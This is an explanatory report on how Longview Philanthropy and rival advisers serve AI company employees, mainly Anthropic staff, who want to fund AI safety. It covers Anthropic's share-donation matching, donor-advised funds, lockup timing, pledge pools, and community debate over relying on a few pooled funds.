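# Longview Philanthropy's advice to AI company employees on funding AI safety

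## How AI company employees came to have money to give

Longview Philanthropy is a donor adviser and grantmaker that focuses on the risks of advanced AI and on nuclear weapons policy. It helps wealthy people decide what to fund, handles checks and paperwork for them, and runs its own funds. Since about 2025, a growing share of its work has been with employees and shareholders of frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. Anthropic is the most important of these companies to Longview's work because its stock market listing on 19 November 2026, at a value of about $1.5 trillion, made many of its staff rich, and because it has unusually close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Many EAs regard AI risk as one of the most important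 causes, so many Anthropic employees have both the money and a reason to fund the work Longview supports.

Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives a rough measure of those ties. It reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, have distanced themselves from the movement. The article also names Longview among the advisory groups likely to receive this money, which is a forecast rather than a record of gifts. It discloses that Transformer's publisher has taken money from Longview.

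### From pay to charity

Frontier AI companies pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Equity in a private company is mostly paper wealth, because there is no open market to sell it on, but its value can rise very fast. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and, as Fiegerman (2026) reported in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, at $965 billion by the start of June. The listing price in November valued the company at nearly four times the February figure.

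Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares to charity with shares of its own. The Information published the terms in October 2026, in Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. For staff who joined by 2024, the company gives three shares for every one the employee gives, on up to half of the employee's stock. For later hires, it gives one for one, on up to a quarter.

Anthropic's S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before it lists, supports the main part of this. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists a donation-matching document among the contracts attached to the filing. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), a Fortune article, gives the matching ratios from the plan documents as three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. It does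 not give the caps of a half and a quarter or the 2024 cut-off. The caps match what Anthropic once advertised to job applicants, first a 3:1 match on up to 50% of an equity grant and later 1:1 on up to 25%.

The difference between the two sets of terms is large. Take two employees with $10 million of stock each, who both give the most that the company will match:

| | Joined by 2024 | Joined later |
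| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock held | $10 million | $10 million |
| Employee gives | $5 million (half) | $2.5 million (a quarter) |
| Company adds | $15 million (3:1) | $2.5 million (1:1) |
| Charity receives | $20 million | $5 million |
| Employee keeps | $5 million | $7.5 million |

So the early employee moves four times as much money to charity from the same holding while giving up only twice as much. Early employees also usually hold more stock, since they received it when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value. A fairly small group of long-serving staff probably controls most of the matched money.

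The company pays its side in Class N common stock, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story. Class N shares carry the same rights as the company's ordinary Class A shares except for voting and conversion, and they generally turn into Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A charity that receives them gets their full financial value but no say in the company. It also bears the market risk, so if the share price halves before it sells, the $20 million in the example becomes $10 million.

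Few of these donors know which charities they want to support when they give. Many use a donor-advised fund (DAF), a charitable account to which they irrevocably donate money or shares. They take the tax deduction immediately and can recommend grants later, in principle years later. Anthropic works with DAF providers such as Daffy. The arrangement is convenient for people with demanding jobs because they can give before deciding where the money should go. It also creates the market for advice, since they still have to make that decision after giving.

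US tax law treats the organisation that runs a DAF as a charity, and charities may not support or oppose candidates for office. An employee who wants to back a candidate must use personal money, with no deduction and no match. Transformer found that Anthropic employees had donated $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians, including the New York assemblyman Alex Bores and the California state senator Scott Wiener. DAF donors can still fund public education and research on AI policy, but an employee who has put half a fortune into a DAF can never use that half for electoral politics.

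Until 2026 most of these holdings were hard to turn into cash. In February, Anthropic gave current and former employees a first big chance to sell through a tender offer, an organised sale of up to $6 billion of shares. Buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers, because many staff thought, correctly at least through November, that the company was worth more than $380 billion.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration statement for a public listing, and it made the filing public on 26 October. In mid-November it was still marketing the shares at $70 to $78, the range in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It priced them at $83 on 18 November and raised a record $81.3 billion. Trading began the next day at $111.50, but the price had fallen to $87.64 by the close on 23 November.

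But most employees cannot yet spend or donate most of this wealth. They are in a lockup, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell most of their shares, and this one also covers gifts. For most holders it lasts up to 180 days, or until 17 May 2027 counted from 18 November, though it could end sooner after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The co-founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days, but part of their stock is eligible for release at around 180 days.

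### Three separate pools

News coverage tends to add up all the money that Anthropic, its founders and its employees have promised to give. Longview's potential clients control only some of it, and the three groups' promises differ in strength.

The founders' pool is the largest and the least certain. All seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their personal equity to philanthropy. Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that they hold about 1.69 billion shares between them. The pledged shares were worth $79 billion at the last private price and are worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83. The pledges can't be enforced. Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its S-1, and the founders have not settled amounts, timing or recipients.

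Anthropic announced its own pool of money for giving, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, in October 2026. It has already contributed 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. But the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still controls the money, and it has given no timetable for paying it out. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has named AI's effect on jobs as one possible use, expects much of its AI safety research to continue inside the company, and has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The fund is therefore not an obvious source of money for independent safety groups.

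The employees' pool concerns Longview most directly. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme. According to TechCrunch estimates cited by Canelakes, employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring in about $53 billion in matching shares, with both valued at $95 a share. At the listing price, the pledged and matching shares would be worth roughly $66 billion in total.

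These are a journalist's estimates, not company figures, but their plausibility can be checked. The match is about 2.3 times the pledges, as expected if around two thirds of the pledged stock qualified for the three-to-one rate and the rest for one-to-one. Anthropic has 5,300 employees. If half of them pledged the whole $23 billion, the average pledge is nearly $9 million. That is startling but not absurd for a company that has grown this fast, and a few hundred early staff surely raise the average far above what a typical participant has pledged.

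| Pool | Value at $83 a share | Who decides where it goes | How firm it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each founder | Revocable; no recipients named |
| Company's Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | Anthropic | Shares contributed; no payout timetable |
| Employees' pledges and match | About $66 billion | Employees, often through DAFs | Estimated; DAF gifts are irrevocable but have no payout deadline |

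In a widely shared blog post of May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the valuations of the leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. That is about 6% of the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025. The Associated Press called the estimate "napkin math", which seems fair. It covers several companies, counts what people intend to give, and predates Anthropic's listing. It is useful as a sense of scale for giving to all causes, of which AI safety would get an unknown share.

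### Giving before the money arrives

People in EA expected this at least a year ahead, and some changed their own plans because of it. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project that monitors for new pathogens and usually gives away half of his income, was considering drawing on his savings to give more. Kaufman (2025) argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that donors who share the outlook of Anthropic's EA-minded staff should give sooner, before the staff's money arrived.

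In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and you have $200,000 to give. If you split it evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. If you give it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. Moving $100,000 forward raises this year's budget by 9%, whereas the same money would have raised next year's by only 1%. Because programmes take time to grow, the early money also lets the charity hire and plan now so that it can use the $10 million well when it comes.

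Kaufman listed the ways this could go wrong: Anthropic might fail, the listing might take years, or the employees might want to fund other things. Readers of his post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, raised stronger doubts. One expected "moderate-heavy disappointment", arguing that people under 40 who come into sudden wealth very rarely give away millions of it, whatever they believed beforehand. Another, thinking of the collapse of FTX, a crypto exchange that had been a major source of EA money, put the chance that Anthropic would never list at 50%. A third was about 95% sure that the AI industry was a bubble, but conceded that early staff would still be very rich if Anthropic's value fell to $100 billion.

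Another objection was that small donors had little left to gain by hurrying. One commenter estimated EA-related funding at about $900 million a year, so a tenfold increase would bring it to $9 billion a year. If the largest funders had seen that much money coming, they should already have moved their own spending earlier, until a dollar given early did no more good than one given later. This reasoning applied most obviously to Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

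That depends on how well the large funders could predict Anthropic's value, and public forecasts at the time were too low. Kaufman used a valuation of $300 billion and a median listing date of June 2027, taken from the prediction site Manifold. Anthropic listed seven months before that date at five times that value. Nine billion dollars would have been 3% of the company at Kaufman's valuation but was only 0.6% at the listing value. Charities seem able to survive even the bubble scenario. If the company were worth $100 billion, the employees' pledges and match would still be worth over $4 billion, which is several years of EA funding at the 2025 rate if all of it went to EA causes.

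The commenter who doubted that people would part with their money may still be right. Pledging shares that were locked up changed little in an employee's daily life, and the test comes when staff can sell. David Callahan, the editor of the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend toward "modest giving or inaction" in their early years of wealth, though he expects Anthropic's people to follow through eventually. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, expects this generation to give faster, but Daffy makes its money from donor-advised funds (DAFs). The participation rate and the irrevocability of DAF gifts both count against the more pessimistic forecasts, but they affect how much money reaches a charitable account, not how soon it reaches a working charity.

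Kaufman's argument, written for December 2025, also applies in December 2026. He expected the large sums to arrive within a few years, and the lockup means that most of them cannot arrive before spring 2027. A donor with cash in hand in December 2026 is therefore still in the year when, in his example, a donation buys more.

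## What Longview offers these donors

AI company employees who ask Longview for help get the service it offers wealthy donors in general, probably in the version it introduced in 2025 for donors who already think they should fund work on AI risk. Longview expects many of those donors to come from the AI industry and has hired with them in mind. Its public pages do not advertise a separate programme for AI company employees.

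### How the service reached AI company staff

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview in 2018 to advise major donors. Its main clients have been people who give more than $1 million a year and might later give far more. According to the EA Forum's entry on *Longview Philanthropy*, the advice is free because other donors cover Longview's running costs. Longview teaches its clients about AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, introduces them to experts and other philanthropists, recommends grants, checks the recipients, and later assesses what the grants achieved.

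Education is a large part of this work because many of these clients made their money elsewhere and have never looked closely at AI risk. In September 2024, for example, Longview and the Astralis Foundation, another adviser to AI safety donors, hosted 25 Nordic philanthropists at a two-and-a-half-day retreat in Stockholm. The guests met technical experts and watched demonstrations of deepfakes and bioweapon design that, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Community* page, only heads of state had seen before.

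People who build frontier models rarely need that kind of introduction. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy announced a lighter service on the EA Forum for donors who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety and already accept the case for doing so. They get an introductory call, Longview's best current AI grant recommendations, and access to the Frontier AI Fund, a private pooled fund it opened in late 2024. Longview said larger donors were still its core focus.

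Its argument for the new tier was that these donors could fill gaps that existing funders leave, and that a dollar spent there can do several times as much good as a dollar from an existing donor. It named three such gaps:

- projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full;
- projects that need, or benefit from, a donor with a particular profile, such as one living in a certain country;
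- projects that would be better off with a wider range of backers.

Longview did not publish a calculation behind "several times", and the multiple must vary a lot between projects. Working at an AI company can also be a drawback for a donor, because some groups that evaluate these companies restrict what they accept from employees. Each additional donor from the same company also does less to diversify a charity's funding. The first Anthropic employee to support a charity funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz makes it less dependent on him, but the twentieth adds much less variety.

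The announcement also mentioned that Longview held a group session for finance professionals in December 2024 and a similar one for employees of a tech company in February 2025. Longview did not name the company, so it is unclear whether it was a frontier AI company.

Longview Philanthropy's *Account Manager, Advising* (2025), a job advert with a deadline of 25 January 2026, sought one person to support traditional philanthropists and another to support AI safety donors "who are themselves technical experts". Longview wrote that many of the major donors then emerging would be "people in or with equity in the AI industry". It also planned to hire an AI Philanthropy Advisor, a senior person to manage relationships with a portfolio of large AI safety donors, but did not plan to advertise that post widely.

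On 9 November 2026, Longview Philanthropy's *About* page listed Koji Flynn-Do as "AI Donor Advisor". By 30 November, Longview had changed the title to "Advisor, AI Program" but still described the job as advising philanthropists and investigating AI grants. That is close to the post Longview had planned, though Longview has not said it hired Flynn-Do to fill it. The page listed 35 staff, up from 24 a year earlier. Ten worked in the AI programme, which had two grantmakers when Longview announced the $100,000 tier.

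Longview withdrew from small donors while expanding its work with large ones. It had launched the Emerging Challenges Fund in August 2022 so that anyone could support work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. In 2025 the fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people, or about $690 each, so a donor at the $100,000 threshold gives as much as 145 of them. Longview announced the fund's closure in *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026), with a last grant round for donations received by 30 September 2026. It said that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained attention and that its own "comparative advantage lies in advising major donors".

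| Annual giving | What Longview offers | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any amount | Emerging Challenges Fund | Closed to new donations |
| Over $100,000 to AI safety, already convinced | Introductory call, AI grant recommendations, private funds | Open |
| Over $1 million | All of this, plus tailored education and reports on outcomes | Open |

Many Anthropic employees could qualify for the middle tier. The later hire described earlier, who had $5 million for charity after the company's match, would reach $100,000 a year by granting 2% of it annually, and $1 million by granting 20%.

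### What a convinced donor still needs

Unlike a newcomer, an AI safety donor at Anthropic has usually already decided that AI risk is a serious problem and that philanthropy can help, and may understand the models better than the adviser does. But such a donor often doesn't know which charities are short of money, whether their leaders are competent, or what other funders have already agreed to pay for. Longview said these donors want advice on the "timing, scale, and direction of their giving".

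Technical expertise helps with some of this. An interpretability researcher can judge a proposal for interpretability research, but is not obviously better than anyone else at judging a plan to influence Congress. Kat Rosqueta, who runs the University of Pennsylvania's Center for High Impact Philanthropy, told Transformer that people absorbed in a demanding tech job have an "ignorance gap" about the problems their communities face. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has criticised EA harshly, told Transformer he would be enthusiastic about Anthropic staff using their money to improve their own industry, since they know it so well. Both can be right, because AI safety is the cause these donors need to learn least about, but even there they know some parts of the field far better than others.

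The adviser therefore has to be able to discuss AI with an expert. Longview asked for an account manager versed in AI safety, and it lets some of its grantmakers advise donors directly. Longview Philanthropy's mid-2026 job advert, *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026), described donor advising as an optional part of the job, done by email, on video calls and at events. A donor can then question the person who investigated a grant. The drawback is that this person has probably already decided the grant is good.

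### From the first call to the report

Suppose the later hire with $5 million in a DAF wants to grant $500,000 a year to AI safety. Longview has published descriptions of most of the steps that would follow, though not always for a donor of this size.

The first step is an introductory call. In 2025 Longview said that its chief executive, Simran Dhaliwal, or one of its AI programme officers would take the call, ask about the donor's interests and circumstances, talk through the top recommendations, and suggest the ones that fit best. The team was larger in late 2026 and, judging by job titles, Flynn-Do or another adviser might take the call instead.

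Longview Philanthropy explains how it chooses its recommendations on its *Grantmaking* page. Staff start with a long list of projects from their own research and their contacts. For the most promising, they ask what the grant would achieve, what would happen without it, how capable the key people are, how cost-effective it looks and how it might fail or do harm. They then try to resolve any remaining questions, settle the budget and make concrete predictions about the results. Longview recommends the grant if at least two members of the team consider it exceptional.

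The donor then gets a written report with a summary, the main premises and evidence, numerical predictions and a plan for tracking progress. It also gives the best case against the grant and explains why Longview recommends it anyway, which is useful because a busy donor is unlikely to look for objections. But not every grant gets such a full report. The mid-2026 advert allowed for "very brief and rapid investigations and writeups where warranted", and the EA Forum's entry on Longview describes its recommendations to large donors as concise. Someone giving $500,000 a year would probably get both short and long reports.

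Next the donor chooses between making grants directly and giving to a pooled fund. With a direct grant, the donor approves each recipient and asks the DAF provider to send the money. Longview says it works with donors who use DAFs. With the Frontier AI Fund, the donor makes one gift and Longview's grantmakers choose the recipients. Longview does not say publicly whether it accepts DAF money for this fund, but it probably does, since DAFs are a common way for American donors to give. Since November 2026, Longview has said that it takes no donations from frontier AI companies or from their founders and board members. That list does not include ordinary employees, so the engineer in this example could give to the fund.

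A donor who prefers a pooled fund still has to decide which one. Besides the Frontier AI Fund and a fund for nuclear weapons policy, Longview runs the Digital Sentience Fund, which it launched in 2025 for work on the possible welfare of AI systems. When Longview promoted its funds on the EA Forum in late 2025, one commenter endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not the Digital Sentience Fund. The commenter expected the Digital Sentience Fund to pay for miscellaneous research and for recruiting people to ask whether present AIs are conscious, but thought the important question was how digital minds would shape the very long-term future. The fund's manager replied that the long-term future was the main goal, and that broader research and recruitment were among the best ways to serve it.

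Before any money is sent, Longview checks the recipient's governance, confirms that it is registered with the right authority and asks whether it expects any big changes. The recipient signs a letter confirming that the money has arrived and agrees to answer later questions from the donor or from Longview.

Longview then checks in with the recipient regularly. Staff assess whether the grant has done any good, how the results compare with what they expected, and whether they would make the same grant again. If the recipient wants a renewal, staff investigate again. Because the predictions are written down, they can be proved wrong, which makes this a more serious test than most charity reporting. Longview has not published its prediction record, so outsiders can't tell how often it is wrong.

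How much of this reaches the donor depends on the route and the size of the gift. On its home page, *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, Longview promises reports on grant outcomes to donors who give over $1 million a year. It does not promise them to donors in the $100,000 tier, though someone who gave $500,000 through direct grants would presumably hear something about the outcomes. Donors to the private funds receive reports that Longview does not publish. Longview argues that this privacy lets the funds support riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. Prospective donors of over $100,000 can ask for the Frontier AI Fund's first report, but outside researchers and employees with $20,000 to give have no public list of the fund's grants to examine.

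### How much money Longview moves

Longview's public totals have risen quickly, but they measure different things.

| Date or period | Amount | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 to September 2025 | $20 million raised, $11.1 million granted | Frontier AI Fund |
| 2025 | Over $60 million | All money Longview directed, for all causes |
| End of 2025 | $89 million | Running total for AI on Longview's website |
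| June 2026 | $266 million | The same running total |

The Frontier AI Fund had raised $8.6 million when Longview announced the $100,000 tier, and had more than doubled that total by September 2025. According to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* page in June 2026, the fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, which works out at about $617,000 each. By the end of August 2026, Longview had removed the dollar figures from the page without giving a reason, but kept the number of organisations.

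The $60 million Longview directed in 2025 was more than twice the 2024 figure. The Frontier AI Fund would have accounted for only a third of the total even if it had spent all of its $20 million by the end of the year. Most of the money therefore moved in other ways, probably much of it through direct grants by donors who took Longview's recommendations. "Directed" also overstates Longview's influence, because some of those donors would have given to similar projects without any advice.

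The AI total rose by $177 million in roughly the first half of 2026, twice as much as Longview had counted in its whole history up to then. One outside forecast, which doubles that rise, is that Longview will direct about $350 million to AI safety in 2026. Longview itself had predicted only that it would pass $100 million that year across all its causes.

The forecast assumes that the second half of the year would look like the first, and there is little reason to expect that. Longview said in another job advert, *Head of Development Operations* (2025), that its clients make gifts of seven, eight and even nine figures. A single gift of $100 million would explain more than half of the rise. Longview has not explained what it adds to the total or when, so some of the rise could also be older grants counted late or multi-year pledges. If Anthropic's tender offer in February funded part of the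 rise, the lockup makes a similar source of money unlikely in the second half.

The $350 million estimate could be too high or too low, since one more very large gift would push the total above it. It is safer to conclude that Longview had probably beaten its own 2026 forecast by June. None of its figures show how much of the money came from AI company staff. These donors may well explain a good part of the growth, which coincided with Longview's work for them, but a few rich people from outside the industry could have produced the same numbers.

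### Coefficient Giving and the other advisers

Longview's main rival for these clients is Coefficient Giving, which began formal work with outside donors in 2024. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising*, Coefficient offers free advice to anyone who wants to give a significant amount. It invites donors who give more than $250,000 a year to contribute to its funds, a higher threshold than Longview's $100,000.

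Longview and Coefficient Giving are looking for much the same donors. Coefficient's job advert *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships* sought someone in the San Francisco Bay Area who could talk as a peer to major donors with "deep technical backgrounds in AI". The team handling AI safety and biosecurity already worked closely with more than two dozen donors. It looked for promising projects that lacked funding, especially ones that would benefit from a wider range of backers, which is nearly the same pitch that Longview made in 2025. Coefficient said that this team gives strategic advice and does not raise money for Coefficient's own funds, whereas Longview offers donors both its own funds and recommendations for direct grants.

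Coefficient is much bigger. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says it had directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. That is more than three times Longview's total for 2025, but it covers all of Coefficient's causes, including global health, so the two may be much closer on AI safety. A later advert, Coefficient Giving's *Managing Director Philanthropic Advisory*, set a goal of eventually directing over $1 billion a year from outside donors and described building a bespoke advisory practice, which has been Longview's selling point since 2018.

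In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) called Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and reported that people expect it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for the new AI money. But Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejected the idea that it is the "Anthropic Foundation" and said he had "basically no idea" how much money would come, because Anthropic's donors are just a collection of individuals.

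An employee who wants a narrower adviser than Coefficient has a few other choices. Astralis and the Effective Institutions Project both advise people who want to give large sums to AI safety. Founders Pledge, which works mainly with entrepreneurs, runs a fund for catastrophic risks. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the fund put just over $1 million into frontier AI projects in those six months. Longview's AI total grew by more than a hundred times that amount over the same period, though it also includes grants that donors made directly.

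## Should these donors rely on a few advisers and funds?

In 2026, people on the EA Forum argued over whether most AI company employees who want to fund AI safety should rely on a few advisers and funds, including Longview, or whether that would give too few people too much control. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and several participants in the debate advise donors for a living.

### The pitching problem

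ElliotTep (2026) made the main case for relying on funds in *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems*. He works at Senterra Funders, which recommends animal welfare funds to Anthropic staff and other donors. A charity that pitches an Anthropic employee directly may gain an advantage over charities that don't, so the others have a reason to do the same. Each then has to pay fundraisers to pursue the same few dozen large donors, and they all end up worse off than if none had started. If 300 charities each pitch the same 50 donors, every donor gets 300 pitches, compared with ten if ten funds pitch them instead.

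ElliotTep also worried that competition for rich donors rewards dishonesty. In his experience, it is fairly common for fundraisers to ask for advice when they want money, or to present a project meant to help chickens as a climate project to a donor who cares about the climate. When donors find out, they trust everyone less and may give less the following year. He asked charities to apply to funds instead of pitching donors, and said that those who pitch anyway should be open about it and make it easy to refuse.

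Lewars, who runs the advisory firm Ultra Philanthropy, wrote in *How (not) to fundraise from Anthropic staff* (2026) that employees of frontier AI companies told him they each get up to 20 cold emails a week from charities and wealth managers. An EA norm against pitching would not stop the wealth managers. He advised charities to become "legibly excellent", which means doing good work that a busy stranger can quickly recognise as good. He thought the most credible way to do this was to earn high ratings from evaluators these employees already trust, such as Longview, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities.

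Institutional funders can also sometimes help charities through the long delay before employees can give their shares, according to a commenter on ElliotTep's post. For instance, a fund with cash from other donors could pay a charity during the lockup, and employees could take over later. The commenter added that institutions know which promising projects they have had to turn down, whereas a donor reading one unsolicited proposal can't tell how it compares with others in the field.

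### The case for more funds

Abraham Rowe, who works on animal welfare, replied that this approach limits both the damage from bad grants and the good from unusual ones. He thought the existing funds hold similar views and the AI funds seem to coordinate heavily. If most donations went through them, a few dozen people would hold most of the power in EA and would take fewer risks. He would be happier with the plan if donors could choose from many good funds with independent views.

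As an alternative, Rowe pointed to the FTX Future Fund, the crypto exchange's charitable arm, which gave individuals called regrantors a budget to grant as they saw fit. He accepted that such a programme wastes money and attracts some grifters, but he expected the best bets to make up for it. Another commenter, who had nearly received money from a regrantor, also wanted more experiments of this kind, despite guessing that a lot of the money was wasted.

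Lewars wants charities to go through intermediaries, but he wants many more intermediaries. He argued in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) that when one funder provides most of a charity's budget, one programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether the charity survives. He had sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. A second funder of the same size, he argued, could step in when the first was wrong, slow or caught in a scandal.

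The danger that worried him most is the "unilateralist's curse". When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs to convince only the most optimistic of them. Suppose that each funder has a 5% chance of backing a particular harmful project and a 50% chance of rejecting a particular good one, and that they all judge independently. The numbers are invented, but they show the trade-off:

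| Number of funders | Chance that someone funds the harmful project | Chance that nobody funds the good one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 12.5% |
| 15 | 54% | Almost zero |

On these numbers, moving from one funder to three prevents most missed opportunities and adds a modest amount of risk. With fifteen funders, the harmful project would more likely than not get funded. Lewars expects fewer than fifteen large funders and thinks they would share their assessments, which should reduce the risk. But sharing assessments also makes their judgments less independent, which removes some of the benefit of having several funders.

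Lewars names Longview as one of the organisations that could grow into a counterweight to Coefficient. On this view, donors who use Longview make the field less dependent on one funder, as long as Longview makes its own judgements.

### Cold outreach and gatekeepers

Siobhan, a commenter on Lewars's post, defended approaching donors directly and reported having done it successfully. Siobhan argued that no donor will ask for more cold emails, but some will respond to a careful approach about a persuasive project. Siobhan also objected to telling charities to impress the advisers donors already trust instead, saying that this may suit those close to these networks but leaves outsiders hoping the existing gatekeepers will notice them.

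Lewars conceded that his advice doesn't solve the problem of access, but still thought cold outreach very likely fails. Neither he nor Siobhan offered figures. Siobhan's successes may have come from donors who weren't getting 20 cold emails a week, while Lewars mostly hears from donors who already want an adviser. Even a tiny success rate might make the emails worthwhile for a charity. If one email in 500 brought in $100,000, each would be worth $200 on average, far more than it costs to send. The better argument against cold outreach is therefore the harm it does to donors and other charities, but that harm gives an individual charity little reason to stop.

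Longview is particularly hard for charities to reach because it has no application process, which *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* criticizes. ElliotTep's advice to apply to a fund therefore doesn't work there. A charity that Longview's staff haven't found can apply to other funders, but if it also doesn't pitch donors, it has no obvious way to reach Longview's clients.

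ElliotTep and Lewars both benefit professionally when donors use intermediaries. Nick, a commenter who works in global health, called people in ElliotTep's position "fund lobbyists" and thought the post could be read as an attempt by ElliotTep to keep competing charities away. He added that thousands of funds and foundations have as much right to lobby Anthropic staff, and that if they all did, the problem would be almost as bad as the one ElliotTep wanted to solve.

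ElliotTep had disclosed his interest in the original post. He replied that his advice does suit his job, but that he believes it. He said that most of the staff he talks to prefer funds, and that he introduces donors to individual charities when they ask. He also said that there are far fewer funds than charities, which is true regardless of his interest, as long as the number of funds that pitch stays small. His claim about staff preferences is weaker evidence, because people who talk to an adviser are more likely than their colleagues to want one.

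Lewars admitted that it is "at best convenient" for an intermediary to recommend intermediaries. He told readers to consult other advisers and to discount his case for new funders because he runs a small fund. He has arranged for outside ethics advisers to raise concerns about his firm, though they have no formal power over him. Longview charges its clients nothing, but it raises money for its own funds and would gain influence if donors took ElliotTep's advice.

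### Lessons from FTX

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable money disappeared. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025), by a forum member called jenn, argues that EAs had only just begun to discuss how sudden wealth affects a community built on trust. A post from April 2022 had described people boasting that they had won grants by pretending to care about a cause. The collapse ended the discussion before anyone had worked out how to prevent this, and jenn feared that Anthropic money would make the same problems worse.

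Rowe's *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026) describes a similar unease. He writes that getting funded during the FTX boom "basically required that you had a pulse and sounded like an EA". He considers Anthropic a legitimate company with many thoughtful staff and doesn't expect another fraud. But he says many people he knows now spend more time trying to influence the company's employees than working out how to do good.

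Rowe takes two competing lessons from FTX. Easy money lowered standards, which is a reason to vet grants carefully, but the regrantors made it possible to fund ideas that established funders would have passed over. A fund can vet grants more thoroughly than most busy employees can, but funds will provide the variety he wants only if there are several that disagree with each other.

The comparison with FTX also has limits. Some charities returned FTX money or repaid it in settlements, but Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the AI industry crashed. FTX's money came from very few people, while Anthropic has thousands of potential donors, so control over their money would become concentrated only if they chose the same advisers. But they all hold the same stock, and spreading donations across more funds would not protect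 charities if the share price crashed before the donors gave or sold their shares.

### How much time and skill donors have

The case for funds is strongest if donors can't choose charities well themselves. ElliotTep reports that most of the Anthropic employees he has talked to don't want to be grantmakers and that some find the pitches stressful. In *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, Allardice and Goldberg (2026) similarly write that some tech donors feel overwhelmed and go back to work without giving, while others fund the first credible organisation with a compelling pitch. Allardice runs GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, and Goldberg founded Founders Pledge, so this evidence also comes from people who compete for donors' money.

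Donors who give between the high six figures and the low seven figures a year probably need outside help, though nobody seems to have published a survey of what they want. jenn expected dozens or perhaps a few hundred engineers to each give this much. If a donor giving $500,000 a year hired a grantmaker for $150,000, the salary would equal 30% of the giving. One commenter on jenn's post expected rich Anthropic staff to pick their own charities, as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, control their own giving, but those two can afford full-time staff.

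Donors who need help don't necessarily need a fund, though, especially in AI safety. ElliotTep's donors want to help animals, and few AI company employees have worked in that field. But AI safety donors who can judge work in their own specialism might get more from Longview's recommendations for direct grants than from its pooled fund, because direct grants let them reject a bad idea. Several people in the debate also liked funding circles, in which donors share information about charities and each decide what to support.

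### How alike the funds are

AI safety money is concentrated. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest with rough estimates, lists 11 funders that together gave about $550 million in 2025. Coefficient gave $400 million of this, or more than 70%, and Longview came second with $60 million. The funders had about 110 full-time staff working on AI safety, 70 of them at Coefficient. Not all of them choose grants, so Rowe's "few dozen people" seems about right.

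It is harder to tell whether those people think alike, but the funders do differ in what they support and when. Coefficient Giving conceded in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that other funders could correct its blind spots. It had been slow to expand its technical safety grants, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund that specialises in urgent gaps, had already been making some. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which he finances, include speed limits and off-switches for AI.

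The funders and advisers also have close links. Coefficient describes Longview as independent but offers to connect its own donors with Longview's pooled fund. Tallinn and Moskovitz are both paying for a new fund called Lightcone Commons. These links fit Rowe's claim that the AI funds coordinate, though coordination can just mean making sure two funders don't pay for the same thing.

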